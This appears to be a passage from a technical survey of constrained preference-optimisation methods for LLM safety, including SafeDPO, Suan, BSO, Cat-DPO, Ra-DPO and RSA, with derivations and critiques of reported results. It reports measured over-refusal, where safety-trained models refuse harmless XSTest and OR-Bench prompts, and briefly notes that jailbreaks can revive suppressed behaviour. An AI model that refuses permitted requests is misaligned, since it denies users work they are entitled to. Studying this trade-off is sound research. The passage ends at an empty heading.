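Any finite penalty on cost leaves some probability of unsafe answers. *SafeDPO* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) returns to the stricter requirement that every response the policy can give has a cost of at most 0. It argues that one round of DPO can meet this requirement if the developer first relabels the preference pairs. The method needs a helpfulness ranking for each pair and a safe/unsafe label for each response, but no reward model, cost model or multiplier.

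### From a hard limit to a rule for pairs

The derivation starts by making the reward of every unsafe response infinitely bad:

r_c(x,y) = r(x,y) if c(x,y) ≤ 0, and −∞ otherwise

The KL penalty stays as it was, so the optimal policy has the familiar form:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r_c(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

Since exp(−∞) is 0, unsafe responses have probability 0. In the running example with β = 1, the weights of A (safe and helpful) and C (a refusal) stay at 1.359 and 0.300, while the weight of B (unsafe, more detailed) drops to 0. Dividing by their sum, 1.659, gives probabilities of 0.819 for A, 0 for B and 0.181 for C. As λ grows, the expected-cost optimum approaches these same probabilities.

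To avoid infinite rewards in the proof, Kim and colleagues first subtract a finite penalty κ from the reward of each unsafe response and then let κ grow. If rewards lie between r_min and r_max, and the reference model gives safe responses a total probability of at least δ, then unsafe responses have a total probability of at most ε once

κ ≥ r_max − r_min + β log((1 − δ)/δ) + β log((1 − ε)/ε)

In the example, δ is 0.8 and rewards range from 0 to 2, so κ = 7.5 is enough to reduce B to one answer in a thousand, though the exact value needed is 6.8.

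The next step turns r_c into preference labels. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a safe response beats an unsafe one with probability σ(∞) = 1, however helpful the unsafe one is. Two safe responses keep their original preference probabilities. For two unsafe responses the reward difference is undefined, and Kim and colleagues leave such pairs out because both responses should end with probability 0. This gives a rule for the dataset:

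- If the preferred response is safe, keep the pair.
- If the preferred response is unsafe and the other is safe, swap them.
- If both responses are unsafe, discard the pair.

Ordinary DPO on the resulting pairs has the same loss as DPO on preferences that follow r_c. In the example, B now loses every comparison, while A still beats C 73% of the time and stays 4.5 times as likely as C.

### What finite training reaches

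After relabelling, the safe response is preferred in every pair that contains one safe and one unsafe response. As an earlier section showed, the DPO loss has no minimum at a finite margin when labels are this one-sided, so training stops before the loss reaches a minimum.

If training in the example stops when A's implicit reward is 5 above B's, B still has a probability of 0.0022. The expected-cost optimum with λ = 6 gives exactly the same policy. So in practice a SafeDPO model also corresponds to a finite penalty on harm, but training length and learning rate, rather than a chosen cost limit, determine that penalty.

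Fitting the pairs does less to exclude harmful answers when responses are long. With β = 0.1, a margin of 5 makes one particular unsafe answer about e⁵⁰ times less likely relative to the safe answer it is paired with, but the policy could still produce thousands of similar answers that no pair contains. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), a report on a Brazilian-Portuguese model with about a billion parameters, found that DPO reached almost perfect accuracy on its training pairs without changing the model's freely generated answers at all. The report's explanation is that the training metric compares two fixed sequences, while behaviour depends on which token the model produces first. The failure may be unusually severe because the model and dataset were small.

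In related work cited in a survey by Liu and colleagues, Lee and colleagues compared a model's internals before and after DPO. They concluded that DPO teaches a model to bypass harmful behaviour learned in pretraining but does not remove it. This would help explain why jailbreaks can bring the behaviour back.

The proof also assumes that the reference model gives safe responses a minimum probability, δ, on every prompt. Kim and colleagues consider this assumption mild because a model can always refuse. A small δ has little effect on the formula, where it appears only inside a logarithm, but a larger one on the data. If the reference model answers a prompt safely 10% of the time and generates both responses in each pair, 81% of the pairs for that prompt contain two unsafe answers, and SafeDPO discards them. The method therefore has the least training data for the prompts where the model is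 most often unsafe.

Wrong safety labels cause a different kind of error. If annotators mark A as unsafe by mistake, the optimal policy excludes both A and B and always refuses. With a finite penalty of 2 on unsafe answers, it would still give A 27% of the time. If annotators instead mark B as safe, the optimal policy again gives B 47% of the time.

### The safety margin

Kim and colleagues expect swapped labels alone to suppress unsafe responses only gradually, so they add a margin Δ. Let h be 1 for an unsafe response and 0 for a safe one, and let m be the reward margin as before. The loss for a pair becomes

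−log σ(m − Δ(h_l − h_w))

After relabelling, h_l − h_w is 1 for a safe response paired with an unsafe one and 0 for two safe responses. Losses with a margin γ, of the form −log σ(m − γ), existed before SafeDPO, and *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) unifies several DPO variants under this form. SafeDPO applies the margin only when the two safety labels differ.

The margin Δ changes the gradient weight of a safe–unsafe pair from σ(−m) to σ(Δ − m). With Δ = 10, the setting in the main experiments, the weight starts at 0.99995, about twice plain DPO's 0.5. At m = 5 it is still 0.993, whereas plain DPO's weight has fallen to 0.007.

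Kim and colleagues prove that the margin Δ does not change the optimum. With or without it, the loss on a safe–unsafe pair approaches 0 only as the unsafe response's probability approaches 0, and the loss on two safe responses doesn't contain Δ.

This argument depends on the labels being perfectly consistent. Suppose annotators label B unsafe in 90% of its comparisons with A, and B wins 73% of the comparisons in which they label it safe. Without a margin, the loss is lowest when A's implicit reward is 2.5 above B's. With Δ = 10, it is lowest when the difference is 12.4. The margin now determines the optimum, and the policy is trained almost as if the disputed label were certain.

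The result also provides little information about a training run that stops before converging. Cherednichenko and Klypa object to this style of argument in general. They argue that training rarely converges in practice, so the shape of the gradient matters more than the optimum. In Kim and colleagues' own tests, a margin of 50 reduced helpfulness, which is consistent with this objection. At β = 0.1, such a margin keeps the weight above 0.5 until the two log-ratios differ by 500, so the loss acts much like the unweighted version of DPO that can make a model degenerate.

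### How SafeDPO performed

The main experiment used Alpaca-7B and PKU-SafeRLHF, the model and dataset from the expected-cost experiments. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned the model on the dataset's responses and used the result as the reference model. Training ran for three passes at β = 0.1. They compared SafeDPO with three versions of DPO: one trained on helpfulness labels, one on harmlessness labels, and one on helpfulness pairs after removing every pair whose preferred response was unsafe. They also trained a Safe RLHF model and tested the public SACPO and P-SACPO models.

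Public reward and cost models scored one response to each test prompt. A response counted as safe if its estimated cost was at most 0. By this measure, 97.2% of SafeDPO's responses were safe. GPT-4, used as a second judge, rated all of them safe. Across five models from 1.5 to 13 billion parameters, the cost model rated between 95.5% and 97.9% of responses safe, with no clear trend by model size.

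Five screened annotators judged two responses to each of 100 questions from three of the models:

| Model | Safe | Helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 43.0% | 86.8% |
| Safe RLHF | 93.2% | 49.7% |
| SafeDPO | 94.3% | 49.9% |

With 200 responses per model, the difference between SafeDPO and Safe RLHF is too small to be meaningful. That is still a good result for SafeDPO, because it is much simpler to train. The annotators found the fine-tuned model by far the most helpful, whereas the reward model and GPT-4 had both rated SafeDPO above it. The annotators had instructions to ignore safety when judging helpfulness, so a working answer to a dangerous question counted as helpful.

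The ranking also depended on the choice of automatic judge. An older pair of reward and cost models gave Safe RLHF a helpfulness score of 10 and SafeDPO 1.3, but Safe RLHF lost its lead under independent judges. The older pair closely resembles the models that Safe RLHF had trained against, and Kim and colleagues take the lost lead as direct evidence of over-optimisation.

XSTest, a benchmark with 250 harmless and 200 unsafe prompts, shows the trade-off between high safety scores and answering harmless prompts. The harmless prompts, such as a question about how to kill someone in a video game, resemble dangerous ones. GPT-5.1 judged the responses.

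| Method | Harmless prompts refused | Safe responses to unsafe prompts |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on helpfulness labels | 0% | 14.5% |
| DPO on filtered helpfulness pairs | 0.4% | 26.5% |
| DPO on harmlessness labels | 4.0% | 81.5% |
| Safe RLHF | 3.2% | 84.5% |
| SACPO | 2.4% | 86.0% |
| P-SACPO | 1.2% | 84.5% |
| SafeDPO | 12.4% | 100% |

Even with no unsafe responses in 200 attempts, the true rate could be as high as about 1.5%. SafeDPO also fully or partly refused 31 of the 250 harmless prompts, compared with 10 for DPO on harmlessness labels and 6 for SACPO.

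The extra refusals are better explained as a failure of generalisation, in which the model applies what it learned from dangerous prompts to harmless ones that use the same words. Kim and colleagues attribute them to the hard constraint, but in the derivation, excluding B raises A's probability as well as C's, and A stays far more likely than a refusal. A harmless question about a video game also has safe answers that the constraint does not exclude. The large margin may contribute to the refusals, but this is untested because Kim and colleagues report XSTest results for only one version of SafeDPO.

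### Does the margin beat well-chosen pairs?

SafeDPO relabels the preference pairs and adds a margin Δ to the loss. Setting Δ = 0 leaves plain DPO on the relabelled data, so the effect of each change can be measured separately. Kim and colleagues added the same margin to their three DPO baselines. Helpfulness is scaled so that the fine-tuned model scores 0 and DPO trained on helpfulness labels scores 10.

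| Training pairs | Helpfulness at Δ = 0 | Safe at Δ = 0 | Helpfulness at Δ = 10 | Safe at Δ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness labels | 10.00 | 38.6% | 9.18 | 51.6% |
| Filtered helpfulness pairs | 9.04 | 50.5% | 8.82 | 62.1% |
| Harmlessness labels | 1.04 | 76.8% | 3.43 | 93.9% |
| SafeDPO's relabelled pairs | Similar to Safe RLHF | Similar to Safe RLHF | 4.86 | 97.2% |

The choice of pairs matters more than the margin. DPO trained on helpfulness labels gave unsafe answers about half the time even with the margin, while training on relabelled pairs without it matched Safe RLHF. But Kim and colleagues understate the margin's effect on the baselines when they call it modest. Adding it to DPO trained on harmlessness labels improved helpfulness and raised the share of safe answers by 17 points, to 3 points below SafeDPO.

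After filtering, unsafe responses lose every remaining comparison, so in the running example the loss has the same limit as SafeDPO's, with probabilities of 0.819, 0 and 0.181. Yet the model trained on filtered pairs was safe only half the time. A result about the optimum can't explain this difference from SafeDPO. The likely reason is that filtering removes exactly the pairs in which the unsafe answer was more helpful. SafeDPO keeps those pairs and swaps their labels, so the model trains on cases where helpfulness and safety conflict.

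Cherednichenko and Klypa compare DPO and SafeDPO more directly, on the eight base models from their IPO test. For plain DPO, they used the safety labels to build pairs in which a safe response is preferred to an unsafe one. They trained SafeDPO on the same dataset, using SafeDPO's own relabelling and margin. The table shows their results averaged over the eight models and, for attacks, over four benchmarks. OR-Bench is another set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous. Suan is their own method, which the next part explains.

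| Method | Successful attacks | Refusals on XSTest | Refusals on OR-Bench | Answer quality (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 41.8% | 4.2% | 1.9% | 4.31 |
| DPO on safe–unsafe pairs | 6.1% | 25.3% | 31.7% | 3.93 |
| SafeDPO | 3.6% | 17.7% | 20.6% | 3.15 |
| Suan | 11.7% | 7.4% | 4.0% | 4.37 |

Plain DPO on safety-selected pairs came close to SafeDPO on safety. It was slightly ahead on two of the four attack benchmarks, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, and behind on the other two. SafeDPO refused fewer harmless requests, perhaps because its data also includes pairs of two safe responses ranked by helpfulness. However, SafeDPO's answers were much worse. Gemma-2's accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 64.3% to 33.2% under SafeDPO, but only to 58.1% under DPO. Attacks on SafeDPO models may therefore have failed partly because the models were too damaged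 to give a usable harmful answer.

The damage contradicts Kim and colleagues' results, and the training set-up may explain why. Cherednichenko and Klypa trained small matrices added to compressed models, with a peak learning rate 200 times that of the original experiments. This kind of training normally uses a higher rate, but a margin of 10 keeps the gradient large for longer, so too high a rate does more harm.

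Neither comparison isolates the margin's effect on every measure that matters. Together they suggest that most of the safety gain comes from choosing or relabelling pairs, and that a moderate margin adds some more.

Other work improves plain DPO by ordering or selecting the training pairs. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, sort safety pairs by difficulty, introduce harder ones as training progresses, and periodically update the reference model. Their method matches the baseline's safety with 75% of the data, and they report that it separates safe and unsafe responses better. Each new reference model resets the margins to zero, so pairs that had nearly stopped contributing return to a weight of 0.5. Nian, Yang and colleagues (2026) select pairs that cover many directions in the model's internal representations. On two models, DPO with 11% of the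 pairs recovered most of the safety gain from the full data.

### Suan and a margin with the opposite sign

Cherednichenko and Klypa hold that DPO and SafeDPO push too hard on pairs that the model already orders correctly. They design the gradient directly instead of deriving it from a reward. The first part of Suan's loss compares the two responses without a reference model:

−log σ(log π(y_w|x) − log π(y_l|x) + τ)

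The second part adds β log cosh(½ log-ratio) for each of the two responses, which pulls both towards their reference probabilities. That pull is never stronger than β/2, so it cannot overwhelm the preference term.

SafeDPO subtracts a margin of 10, which requires more separation between the safe and unsafe responses, while Suan adds τ = 1, so a pair loses its influence earlier. Suan's two terms can also balance at a finite point, unlike in SafeDPO. At β = 0.1, if the reference model strongly favored the unsafe response and each response had its own parameters, the terms would balance once the safe response was about seven times as likely as the unsafe one. Suan thus directly targets the requirement that the safe response be the more likely one, which the DPO loss leaves out.

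On Gemma-2, both DPO and SafeDPO made the preferred responses much less probable, so relabelling does not prevent the likelihood displacement that SafeDPO inherits from DPO. Suan largely avoided this problem, kept answer quality at the level of the fine-tuned models, and refused few harmless requests. But its average attack success rate was about three times SafeDPO's and twice plain DPO's, so Cherednichenko and Klypa are generous in describing its safety as closing the gap with DPO.

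Response length may be one reason. A 20-token refusal with a probability of 0.5 per token has a log-probability of −13.9, while a 200-token unsafe answer with a probability of 0.8 per token has −44.6. Because the refusal already scores higher, Suan's preference term gives this pair almost no weight, although the model might still comply most of the time with differently worded answers. DPO would give the same pair a weight of 0.5 at the start of training.

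### BSO and the origin of the margin

Nguyen and colleagues make a theoretical objection. They call SafeDPO's margin a heuristic, because Kim and colleagues add it after the derivation instead of obtaining it from the objective. Their alternative, Bregman Safety Optimization (BSO), starts from the finite penalty κ. Let s be 1 for an unsafe response and 0 for a safe one. At the optimum for the reward r − κs, every pair satisfies

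m + κ(s_w − s_l) = r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l)

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the right-hand side is the log-odds that labellers find y_w more helpful. A policy that satisfies this equation for every pair is therefore the optimal safe policy. Nguyen and colleagues write the condition as an equality between the odds against y_w in the labels and the model's ratio, R = exp(−m − κ(s_w − s_l)).

Training then has to bring the two ratios together, and BSO measures their distance with a *Bregman divergence*. This takes a convex function and measures how far its value at one point lies above the tangent drawn at another. The divergence is zero only when the points coincide, so each strictly convex function gives a valid loss. One choice, related to logistic regression, gives

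−log σ(m + κ(s_w − s_l))

This is SafeDPO's loss with κ in place of Δ, so the margin does have a derivation.

But the optimum of this formula depends on the labels. On the original helpfulness labels, κ = 2 gives the expected-cost optimum for λ = 2, in which B keeps a probability of 0.108. In theory, then, BSO can produce in one round a policy that takes SACPO two. On SafeDPO's relabelled pairs, B always loses, so its probability approaches 0 whatever the margin. Kim and colleagues are therefore right that Δ leaves the optimum unchanged on the relabelled pairs, and Nguyen and colleagues are right that κ determines it on the original labels.

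In practice, BSO also uses SafeDPO's relabelling, because large values of κ make training on the original labels unstable. It swaps or drops the same pairs and keeps a moderate κ in the loss. The theorem about recovering the optimum for κ then no longer applies, and the margin is again added to pairs whose labels already favour safety.

Only the choice of convex function is new. DPO's weight on a pair never exceeds 1. BSO's default weight is proportional to R^(1+a) + R^(−a), where a controls how fast it grows, so it keeps rising for safe–unsafe pairs that fall short of the margin. Nguyen and colleagues got their best results with κ = 30 and a = 0.2. With those values, the formula would initially give a safe–unsafe pair about 2 × 10¹⁵ times the weight of a safe–safe pair. The training runs probably relied on clipping or rescaling the gradients, since otherwise safe–safe pairs would have had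 almost no influence.

BSO was tested on PKU-SafeRLHF with two small models, of 0.5 and 3 billion parameters. Among the methods compared, which included fine-tuning, Safe RLHF, SACPO and SafeDPO, only BSO improved both helpfulness and safety on both models. The gain was smaller on the larger model. On the 0.5-billion model, both scores collapsed when a reached 0.6, and safety dropped when κ reached 40. The baselines did not include plain DPO on pairs selected for safety, so these results do not show that a new loss is better than a good choice of data.

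### A margin for each kind of harm

A single margin applies equally to every safe–unsafe pair. In *Cat-DPO*, Yang, Nian and colleagues (2026) argue that the resulting models look safe on average but remain relatively unsafe in a minority of harm categories. For example, if ten categories are equally common and a model gives unsafe answers to 1% of prompts in nine of them and 30% in the tenth, its overall unsafe rate is only 3.9%.

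Cat-DPO sets a separate constraint for each category and derives a margin from each constraint. The margin rises while the model still produces unsafe responses in that category and falls once the model improves. This resembles the updates to λ in the expected-cost methods, but with one adjustable number per category. Yang and colleagues compare Cat-DPO with six other preference methods on two models and report better average helpfulness and harmlessness, and a smaller gap between the safest and least safe categories.

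If a margin affected only the speed of convergence, adjusting it by category would bring no benefit once training had run long enough. The reported improvement is further evidence that the limited length of training determines how safe these models become. Cat-DPO also needs enough unsafe responses in each category to adjust the margin, and these are hard to obtain for harms that occur once in many thousands of answers. Within a category, it still gives a vague hint about a weapon the same margin as complete instructions for making one.

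## Adding a measure of rare, severe outcomes

Suppose two models produce mostly harmless answers, which have zero cost. 10% of the first model's responses have a cost of 1, and 1% of the second model's responses have a cost of 10. Both models have an average cost of 0.1, so a limit on expected cost can't distinguish them. But the worst 1% of responses have a mean cost of 1 for the first model and 10 for the second.

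### Two measures of the tail

*Conditional value-at-risk* (CVaR) is the mean of the worst outcomes. If q is the share of outcomes to average, the CVaR of a cost C is

CVaR_q(C) = min over η of [η + E[max(0, C − η)] / q]

The number η is a threshold, and the second term averages the excess above it. For the first model with q = 0.01, the expression equals 10 at η = 0 and reaches its minimum of 1 at η = 1. For the second model, the minimum is 10.

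The *entropic risk measure* uses all outcomes but weights high costs exponentially:

ERM_μ(C) = (1/μ) log E[exp(μC)]

The entropic risk is close to the mean cost plus μ/2 times the variance when μ is small, and approaches the highest possible cost as μ grows. The same formula with reward in place of cost gives the optimal value of the KL-regularised objective, which is why that optimum favours high rewards.

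| Measure | Cost 1 in 10% of responses | Cost 10 in 1% of responses |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| CVaR, worst 10% | 1 | 1 |
| CVaR, worst 5% | 1 | 2 |
| CVaR, worst 1% | 1 | 10 |
| Entropic, μ = 0.1 | 0.105 | 0.170 |
| Entropic, μ = 1 | 0.159 | 5.40 |

CVaR over the worst 10% is the same for these two models, so a developer needs some idea of how rare the feared outcome is before choosing q. The entropic measure has no tail cutoff, but its result depends heavily on μ and on the units of cost.

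### Static and nested measures

A *static* risk measure is applied once to the total cost of the finished response, while a *nested* one is applied at every token, working backwards from the end of the response.

The static and nested CVaR can differ a lot. Suppose a response has two tokens, and each independently adds a cost of 1 with probability 10%. The total cost is 2 in 1% of responses and 1 in 18%, so the worst tenth has a mean cost of 1.1, which is the static CVaR for q = 0.1. The nested CVaR starts with the second token, whose worst tenth has a cost of 1 whatever came before. It then adds the cost of the first token's worst tenth, which is also 1, for a total of 2, even though only 1% of responses have a cost that high. With 200 such tokens, the nested CVaR would be 200, a cost that occurs with probability 10⁻²⁰⁰.

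The entropic measure doesn't have this problem. The exponential at one step undoes the logarithm from the next step, so the static and nested versions agree as long as μ stays the same.

Zhang, Li and colleagues prefer nested measures in *Risk-aware Direct Preference Optimization under Nested Risk Measure* (NeurIPS 2025). They grant that static measures are easier to interpret, but note that the best policy under a static measure may depend on the history as well as the current state. This matters less for language models than for robots, because a language model already conditions each token on the prompt and everything it has written. The more practical advantage of a nested measure is that it splits the problem into one small problem per token.

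### Token-level DPO

The Ra-DPO method builds on *token-level DPO* (TDPO), which Zeng and colleagues proposed in 2024. Here s_t is the prompt plus the first t − 1 tokens of a response. Q(s_t, z) is the expected reward of the finished response if the next token is z and the reference model writes the rest, and V(s_t) is the average of Q(s_t, z) over tokens z drawn from the reference model. The difference Q(s_t, z) − V(s_t) is called the *advantage* of token z.

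At each position, TDPO looks for the next-token distribution that maximises the average advantage minus β KL(π || π_ref). The derivation of the DPO optimum applies again, with tokens in place of responses:

π*(z|s_t) = π_ref(z|s_t) exp(Q(s_t, z)/β) / Z(s_t)

Solving for Q gives

Q(s_t, z) = β log(π*(z|s_t) / π_ref(z|s_t)) + β log Z(s_t)

Averaging this over the reference model's tokens gives V, in which the log-ratio turns into a KL divergence with a minus sign:

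V(s_t) = −β KL(π_ref || π*) + β log Z(s_t)

The advantage of the actual token y_t is therefore

β log(π*(y_t|s_t) / π_ref(y_t|s_t)) + β KL(π_ref || π*)

where the KL divergence compares the two models' next-token distributions after s_t.

Appending a token has a certain result, so Q(s_t, y_t) equals V(s_{t+1}). When one adds up the advantages along a response, all the intermediate values cancel, which leaves the response's reward minus V at the prompt. That last value is the same for both responses in a pair. The reward difference is then DPO's usual reward margin plus β times the difference between two *sequential KL* terms:

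SeqKL(x,y) = Σ_t KL(π_ref(·|s_t) || π(·|s_t))

Ordinary DPO's KL penalty is already a sum over tokens, although descriptions of both token-level methods could suggest that DPO ignores them. By the chain rule, KL(π || π_ref) for whole responses equals the sum of the next-token divergences, averaged over responses sampled from the policy π. TDPO has an extra term because its Q is defined with the reference model finishing the response, whereas in the DPO optimum the optimised policy finishes it. The extra term also uses the opposite direction, KL(π_ref || π), and is computed only at token positions in the dataset's responses.

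### From an average to a risk measure

Ra-DPO replaces the average in V by a risk measure Φ. In compact form, the value of a partial response becomes

W(s_t) = Φ[Q(s_t, z)], with z drawn from π_ref

where Q(s_t, y_t) = W(s_{t+1}) and the value of a finished response is its reward. This is the nested recursion from the two-token example. The intermediate values cancel as before, so the risk measure doesn't change the total reward of any response. It changes which policy is optimal for that reward.

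Substituting the formula for Q, and taking β log Z out of Φ because it is the same for every token, gives the advantage of y_t as

β log(π*(y_t|s_t) / π_ref(y_t|s_t)) − Φ[β log(π*(z|s_t) / π_ref(z|s_t))]

The second part, summed over positions and written with a plus sign, becomes β times the *sequential risk ratio*:

D(x,y) = Σ_t Φ[log(π_ref(z|s_t) / π(z|s_t))], with z drawn from π_ref

The resulting loss for a pair is

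L = −log σ(u − δ)

u = β log(π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x))

δ = β D(x,y_l) − β D(x,y_w)

Here u is the reward margin m of ordinary DPO. If Φ is the plain average, then D is the sequential KL divergence and the loss is the same as TDPO's.

Moving the minus sign inside Φ doesn't change the result when Φ is an average, but it does when Φ is a risk measure. The low tail of log(π/π_ref) is the high tail of log(π_ref/π), so the Φ in D has to average the opposite tail from the Φ in W. Zhang and colleagues use the symbol Φ for both. They require a concave measure, which suits rewards, but the CVaR formula in their appendix averages high values, which is what D needs. Their entropic formula has exp(−μC) and needs the opposite sign to measure drift. For the entropic measure, moving β outside Φ also changes μ.

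With these signs, each term of D in the entropic version is the Rényi divergence of order 1 + μ, which approaches the KL divergence as μ goes to 0.

### The gradient and the second version

The gradient follows from the chain rule, as it did for DPO:

∇L = −σ(δ − u) [∇u − ∇δ]

The weight σ(δ − u) lies between 0 and 1. The preprint by Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) and its NeurIPS version both mistakenly omit the σ, giving the weight as δ − u. This can't be a difference in notation, because u and δ are both 0 at the start of training, so the printed weight would be 0 and the model would never learn. Later, it would turn negative for every pair with u above δ, which would reverse the training on those pairs. The loss is correct, so automatic differentiation gives the right weight.

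For the earlier pair, with log-ratios of +2 and −3 and β = 0.1, u is 0.5. If the sequential risk ratio is 4 along the preferred response and 9 along the dispreferred one, δ is also 0.5. The loss is then 0.693 and the weight 0.5, the same as before training, whereas plain DPO would give a loss of 0.474 and a weight of 0.378. The pair keeps more of its influence because the policy has drifted further along the dispreferred response.

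The formula for δ has an odd consequence. A larger D(x,y_w) raises u − δ and so lowers the loss, which means that this version rewards drift along the preferred response. The second version, Ra-DPO2, uses

L = −log σ(u − αδ₂)

where δ₂ has the same value as δ, but training treats D(x,y_w) as a constant. The preferred response's drift then still affects the weight, but the loss no longer pushes it up. α sets the strength of the term. In the example, α = 0.5 gives a loss of 0.576 and a weight of 0.438. TDPO has a corresponding second version.

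### What kind of risk this is

In many applications of nested risk measures, the uncertainty is in how the environment responds to an action. When a robot turns left, for example, the measure covers the places where it may end up. In text generation, the next state is always the old text plus the chosen token. If Φ covered only that deterministic transition, it would return the value unchanged, and the method would reduce to the risk-neutral one.

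Ra-DPO measures risk over the tokens that the *reference model* might write next, given a prompt and part of a response from the dataset. The tail consists of tokens that the policy makes much less likely than the reference model does. The measure doesn't cover the policy's own responses or the harm they might do.

Suppose the reference model gives three possible next tokens probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and the last one begins a dangerous answer. One policy lowers the dangerous token's probability to nearly zero and adds the difference to the most likely token. Another policy raises the dangerous token's probability to 0.5 and scales the other two down by the same factor.

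| Measure of drift | Dangerous token falls to 0.0001 | Dangerous token rises to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| KL(π \|\| π_ref), as in RLHF | 0.009 | 1.61 |
| KL(π_ref \|\| π), as in TDPO | 0.036 | 0.64 |
| CVaR, worst 1% | 4.61 | 0.68 |
| Entropic, μ = 5 | 3.68 | 0.68 |

Both KL divergences are larger for the policy that adopts the dangerous token, but the two risk measures penalise removing it most. This suits the aim of preserving rare abilities, because a token that the reference model uses once in a hundred times may be the right one in those cases. For safety, it can work against the rest of the loss. If a token that the reference model seldom uses makes a dispreferred answer dangerous, u lowers that token's probability while the risk term penalises the reduction.

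Zhang and colleagues aim to avoid the damage that drift can do to reasoning and decision-making. They warn that Ra-DPO may not be fully effective for moderating harmful content or detecting toxicity, and suggest adding risk awareness to Safe RLHF or SACPO for those tasks.

Measuring drift this way requires no sampling. The network outputs the probability of every possible next token, so the software can compute even a very thin tail exactly. However, this method needs the reference model's full distribution at every position, whereas plain DPO needs only one log-probability per response from that model and can store it in advance.

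### How Ra-DPO performed

The first experiment used GPT-2 Large and IMDb film reviews. It compared TDPO with the first version of Ra-DPO, which used CVaR at μ = 0.95, 0.97, 0.98 and 0.99. Ra-DPO ordered about as many pairs correctly as TDPO, or more, and had a lower sequential KL.

Zhang and colleagues call μ a risk control parameter but don't link it to a particular definition of CVaR, so it's unclear how strict these settings are. If μ is the level in the appendix's definition, 0.99 means the average over the worst 1% of next tokens. Under another common convention, it would mean the average over the worst 99%, which is nearly the plain average.

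The second experiment trained Pythia models with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues. It compared the second versions of TDPO and Ra-DPO at α = 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, with the same CVaR settings and with the entropic measure at μ = 5, 7 and 9. All methods used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, and β was 0.1 where it applied. Ra-DPO almost always had lower sequential KL and higher accuracy on pairs.

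Accuracy was low for every method. On the smaller model it ranged from roughly 53% to 59%, and guessing would give 50%. When the researchers repeated one comparison on that model with three random seeds, Ra-DPO's accuracy was comparable to TDPO's but varied less between runs, and its drift stayed low. The evidence for lower drift is therefore stronger than the evidence for higher accuracy.

Lower drift is also close to what the loss directly optimizes. At the same α, a CVaR term can be far larger than a KL term, as the table above shows, so Ra-DPO may penalize drift more heavily than TDPO does with the same coefficient. A fairer test would tune TDPO until it drifted as little as Ra-DPO and then compare the quality of the two models. The researchers found that Ra-DPO's advantage in drift was greatest at small α, and suggest that this is because the risk ratio accumulates over steps. Another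 reason may be that KL shrinks faster than CVaR as changes in the probabilities get smaller. Halving a small change cuts the KL divergence to about a quarter but the CVaR only to about half.

In the third experiment, models trained on the dialogue data answered AlpacaEval prompts. The length-controlled win rate corrects for judges' tendency to favour longer answers. Zhang and colleagues give error margins of 0.4 to 0.6 points for the length-controlled rates and 1.6 to 1.9 points for the plain ones.

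| Method | Length-controlled win rate (%) | Plain win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 44.7 | 51.1 |
| KTO | 50.2 | 51.5 |
| PPO, offline variant | 51.9 | 52.1 |
| TDPO, second version | 52.2 | 52.2 |
| TDPO, first version | 53.0 | 51.9 |
| Ra-DPO, first version | 53.9 | 53.5 |
| Ra-DPO, second version | 55.7 | 52.1 |

The win rates without length control are too close to separate the methods. With length control, the second version of Ra-DPO leads its TDPO counterpart by 3.5 points and DPO by 11. TDPO already has most of that lead over DPO, so most of it comes from the token-level term rather than the risk measure.

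The paper identifies the opponent as a GPT-4 model in the caption of these results, but as a Pythia assistant with 12 billion parameters in the text. The Pythia assistant is more plausible, because small Pythia models would be unlikely to win half their comparisons against GPT-4. If the opponent was the Pythia assistant, the scores show improvement over a weak model from 2023.

None of the three experiments measured harm or tested reasoning, the ability the method is supposed to protect. They also used the same default β for all the DPO-type methods, although the best β can differ a lot between losses.

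### Putting the risk measure on cost

*Risk-aware Stepwise Alignment* (RSA), which Zhang and colleagues introduced in December 2025, follows the suggestion to combine risk awareness with SACPO. It keeps a reward and a separate cost, and defines the values of both through nested risk measures. At each token, the policy maximises the reward advantage minus the KL penalty, subject to a limit on

current cost + average cost advantage + β KL(π || π_ref)

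The KL divergence appears in the limit because the bound on the new policy's cost is less certain the further the policy moves. With a multiplier λ on the limit, the best next-token distribution is

π_λ(z|s_t) ∝ π_ref(z|s_t) exp((Q^r − λQ^c) / ((1 + λ)β))

where Q^r and Q^c are the risk-aware values of reward and cost after token z. The factor 1 + λ is new compared with the expected-cost methods. Raising λ now increases the penalty on cost and the pull towards the reference model at the same time.

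This limits how far the multiplier can lower the probability of an unsafe answer. If the three answers from the running example are single tokens and β = 1, the unsafe answer B has a probability of 0.167 at λ = 2, compared with 0.108 under the ordinary constraint. As λ grows without limit, the exponent approaches −Q^c/β, and B's probability falls only to 0.084. A smaller β would lower it further.

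RSA then splits this policy into a helpfulness round and a safety round, as SACPO does. The paper's formula for the safety round multiplies by exp(+Q^c/β′), with β′ = (1 + λ)β/λ. If Q^c is cost, this makes costly tokens more likely, and the derivation requires a minus sign. The formula is correct as printed if Q^c instead means harmlessness, the negative of cost, as it does in the later Bradley-Terry step. The split also requires a KL coefficient of (1 + λ)β in the helpfulness round, where the paper's formula has β.

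The training loss for the safety round is Ra-DPO2 with safety labels, and with the helpfulness-aligned policy π_r in place of π_ref:

−log σ(u − αδ′)

The risk measure in δ′ again covers next tokens, this time drawn from π_r, and applies to log(π_r/π). The loss contains no cost value, so, as in plain DPO, it doesn't depend on how harmful the unsafe answer is. RSA's objective concerns the tail of cost, but its loss responds directly only to the tail of drift from π_r. Experiments are needed to test whether this suppresses severe harm.

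Zhang and colleagues also prove that an idealised version of their algorithm improves the reward at every step and keeps the cost within its limit. The practical version trains on pairs using coefficients chosen in advance, without computing the advantages or enforcing a limit, so the proof provides little evidence about the models in the experiments. A variant, RSA(P), averages network weights in the same way as P-SACPO.

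### How RSA performed

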